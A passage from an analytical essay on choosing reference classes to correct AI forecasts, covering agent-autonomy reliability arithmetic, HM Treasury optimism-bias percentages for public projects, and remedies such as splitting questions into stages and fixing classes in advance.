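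The three schemes give the same answer on revenue, and it doesn't match the record. One reason is that they describe how long a technology takes to change an economy, and AI revenue is still small relative to the economy. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $105 billion on an annualised basis, about a third of one per cent of US output. Revenue could triple or quadruple in a year even if the wider transformation takes decades. The schemes may still be right about how large revenue can become by 2040, but they don't justify lowering a forecast for next year.

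Brooks's scheme can also be read as saying that companies buy AI because of hype. Revenue would then rise quickly and could collapse just as quickly, which is a reason to widen the forecast's range more than to shift it.

The proof question shows that the right class can depend on the answer. Under Brooks's scheme, a proof that needs a new idea might take ten or twenty years, while one that needs only better versions of existing models could come within months. Nobody can tell which kind of proof a famous problem needs until someone solves it. Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme is clearer here, because they expect hard limits on the speed of discovery where it requires experiments on people or organisations, and a proof requires none. Mathematicians do have to check the proof, so a question that resolves when the proof is accepted requires forecasting both the methods and how fast the profession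 works.

Two of the schemes have no class for the risk threshold, because the outcome is a company's announcement. The announcement could also shift two forecasts in opposite directions. If a company declares that a model can help with serious cyberattacks, forecasts of capability may have been too low, but the company may hold the model back, which would make forecasts of its release too early.

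For the driverless share of rides, all three schemes give a sensible answer, but it may be several years out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a chess program can improve by playing itself for a few hours, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, because safety limited how fast each round could grow. This explains the late launches, but it is a weaker guide to growth after launch, when the share of rides starts to resemble revenue, a small quantity that multiplies each year.

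### Autonomy

Questions about how much AI agents can do alone are the hardest to classify, because measured task length has met or exceeded most forecasts, while predictions that agents would work as employees in 2025 were mostly too early.

Both records could come from the same underlying trend. Suppose a system has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work. METR's 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, from May 2026, then implies a 99% horizon of

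$$3.1\times\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.80}\approx 0.14\text{ hours},$$

or about eight minutes. An employer who can check the work may be content with 80%. One who wants to hand over a job and stop checking may need something closer to 99%.

The gap also translates into a delay. If task length doubles at a steady rate, then any length that the system reaches at 80% reliability it reaches at 99% after another

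$$\log_2\frac{\ln 0.80}{\ln 0.99}\approx 4.5$$

doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about 18 months, and at one every seven months, 31 months. On these figures, a system that completes a full working day's task 80% of the time would arrive about five and a half months after May 2026, and one that does so 99% of the time about two years after. A forecaster could be right about the first date and, by treating it as the date for an unsupervised employee, be a year and a half too early.

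The 18 months is only an illustration, because real agents don't fail at a constant rate and people can design work so that errors do little harm. There are other reasons to expect a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" that has held back agents for tasks such as booking travel, where mistakes are too harmful for agents to learn by making them. Much of what employees know is also unwritten, and an agent would have to learn it separately in each organisation.

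It is safer to treat questions about autonomy as two classes. If a question resolves on a test of task length, it belongs with test scores, and the forecaster can extend the trend. Questions that resolve on agents doing jobs belong with applications. For these, the forecaster should move the date later unless people will be checking the work, though there is little track record for this class.

Some questions are hard to classify. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make planners rethink long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both sound like milestones in autonomy. One demonstration would settle the first, but the second depends on how companies organise their research and how they count the automated share, so it is much closer to a question about adoption.

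### How the British government assigns projects to types

Government planners have faced this problem for longer than AI forecasters. British departments correct their estimates for public projects by type, using percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, a 2003 supplement to its Green Book guide to appraising public spending. The following increases come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past overruns.

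| Project type | Added to cost | Added to building time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 54% |
| Outsourcing | 41% of running costs | No figure |

These figures, which the Treasury calls upper bounds, are the average overruns of past projects at the outline business case stage, so individual projects can overrun by more.

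Planners assign a project to a class by its dominant characteristics. A building or civil engineering project counts as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique, or highly complex. Applying these tests takes some judgment, but a planner can do it before knowing anything about the project's costs.

Mixed projects follow a rule about separation. If a planner can separate the parts physically, each part gets its own correction, and software and outsourcing always count as separate projects. If the standard and non-standard parts of a building are inseparable and each is significant, which the Treasury sets at more than 35%, the planner weights the two corrections by their share of the capital cost. In the Treasury's worked example, a building is 30% non-standard and 70% standard:

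$$0.30\times 51\%+0.70\times 24\%=32.1\%.$$

The example seems to break the Treasury's own rule. Its 30% non-standard share is below the threshold, so the building should have counted as standard and received a 24% correction. The threshold also makes the correction jump from 24% at a 34% non-standard share to almost 34% at a 36% share. A planner who wanted a building to look cheaper would have a reason to argue for a slightly lower non-standard share. Weighting every mixed project, as the example does, avoids this jump.

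Planners start with the full correction for a project's type and reduce it only for specific risks that they have dealt with, and the Treasury wants independent verification. For example, a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million starts with a 51% increase. Its planners have hired experienced contractors, reused a proven design and surveyed the site, among other steps, which removes about 24% of the correction and lowers it to 39%. An AI forecaster could likewise start with the full correction for a question's class and reduce it for each cause of past errors that the new forecast already avoids.

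Planners get no percentage adjustments for a project's benefits, because Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend any. The Treasury tells them to work out how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. The same approach suits a class of AI questions with no track record, such as those about new kinds of risk threshold. A forecaster can leave the forecast unadjusted and say how wrong it would have to be to change the decision based on it.

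The current edition of the UK government's guidance, *The Green Book (2026)*, dated 5 February 2026, recommends that departments first measure their own average past errors on similar projects, or those of similar public bodies, and use the generic percentages only if they have no such data. The class then depends on who is forecasting as well as on the type of project, so two departments building similar offices could use different corrections. The percentages in the older supplement still reflect projects from before 2002, and the Treasury's page for it shows no update since 2013.

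The Treasury's corrections all raise estimates of cost and delay, so a planner who picks the wrong project type still moves the estimate in the right direction. AI question classes have errors in opposite directions, so correcting for the wrong class can be worse than making no correction. If a question could belong to either of two such classes, there is much stronger reason to keep the correction small than there would be for a hospital project.

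### Three remedies and their costs

#### Splitting the question into stages

Many questions that are hard to classify contain several easier ones. Sarma and colleagues divide AI milestones into the first existence of a capability, its operational deployment, and the start of its measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. For ordinary products, the corresponding stages are capability, release and uptake.

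Take an invented forecast of when AI agents will handle a tenth of customer-service calls. The forecaster expects 12 months until the capability exists, six more until companies release it, and 24 more until uptake reaches a tenth, for a total of 42. Suppose that in the past capabilities took 0.7 times as long as forecast, releases 1.5 times and uptake 1.3 times. The corrected total is

$$0.7\times 12+1.5\times 6+1.3\times 24=48.6\text{ months}.$$

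A forecaster who put the whole question in the capability class would have said 29 months.

Splitting a question into three stages means learning three corrections, which is harder than learning one. If each stage's correction is uncertain by four months and their errors are independent, the total is uncertain by $4\sqrt3\approx6.9$ months. If a single correction for the whole question were uncertain by five months, splitting would reduce mean squared error only if it removed a bias of more than $\sqrt{48-25}\approx4.8$ months.

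The records for separate stages are also poor. A company may develop a capability without telling anyone, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can establish the broad abilities that matter most. They also warn that the long gaps between stages seen with electricity may not recur with software that spreads over the internet, or with AI systems that could help deploy themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor add that applications and adoption change each other, so the stages don't follow in a neat order.

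Splitting a yes-or-no question into stages can also make the forecast too low. Multiplying three probabilities of 80% gives 51%, and multiplying six gives 26%. This is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have already happened. For example, a company that has built and tested a capability is much more likely to release it than a company picked at random, so using the random company's probability for the release stage would underestimate the answer.

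#### Weighting several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes can give each a weight, as planners do for combined buildings. These weights handle doubt about which class the question is in, whereas partial pooling handles a class with little data.

Averaging two corrections can be misleading when they have opposite signs. Suppose a question about agents is equally likely to belong with test scores, where outcomes run 1.4 times the forecast, or with applications, where they run 0.7 times the forecast. The average correction in log units is almost zero, so the forecast barely changes, even though neither class supports it. It is better to correct the forecast separately for each class and combine the two distributions. If each has a standard deviation of 0.30 in log units, the combined standard deviation is about 0.46. The centre barely moves, but the spread grows by about half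 because the class is uncertain.

Choosing the weights takes judgment. Planners can use shares of capital cost, which they have to estimate anyway. AI questions have no equivalent measure, and a forecaster who sets the weights after seeing the two corrections can produce any result between them.

#### Fixing the class in advance

Assigning the class before looking at the corrections keeps a forecaster from choosing the class that gives the number they want. Suppose a question has four plausible classes, the true correction is zero for all of them, and each measured correction is off by chance with a standard deviation of 20%. A forecaster who always picks the highest correction will raise the forecast by about 21% on average, and one who wants a lower number can pick the lowest. Forecasters may do this without intending to, because a class whose correction agrees with what they already believe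 will tend to seem like the natural one.

A simple remedy is for the forecaster to write down the question's class and the reason for it before looking at any past errors. The class depends on whether a test, a purchase, a company's announcement or a machine working in public will decide the outcome. Someone else can assign the class independently, and if the two disagree, the question needs to be split or weighted across classes. Open Philanthropy did the same with its four themes for the Metaculus tournament.

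Question classes that are fixed early go out of date. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, announced that he was separating his yearly reviews from his 2018 prediction tables, partly because many things had gone in directions that nobody expected eight and a half years earlier. He will still review three sets of technologies each January. A forecaster in 2018 would have had no class for language-model revenue or task length, and would probably have put questions about both into existing classes.

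A forecaster can limit this by setting a date for revising the classes and applying any revision only to questions that nobody has forecast yet. A few forecasts will then go out with a correction that the forecaster already suspects is wrong. Recording those cases, along with the class the forecaster would now choose, takes little effort and provides evidence for the next revision.
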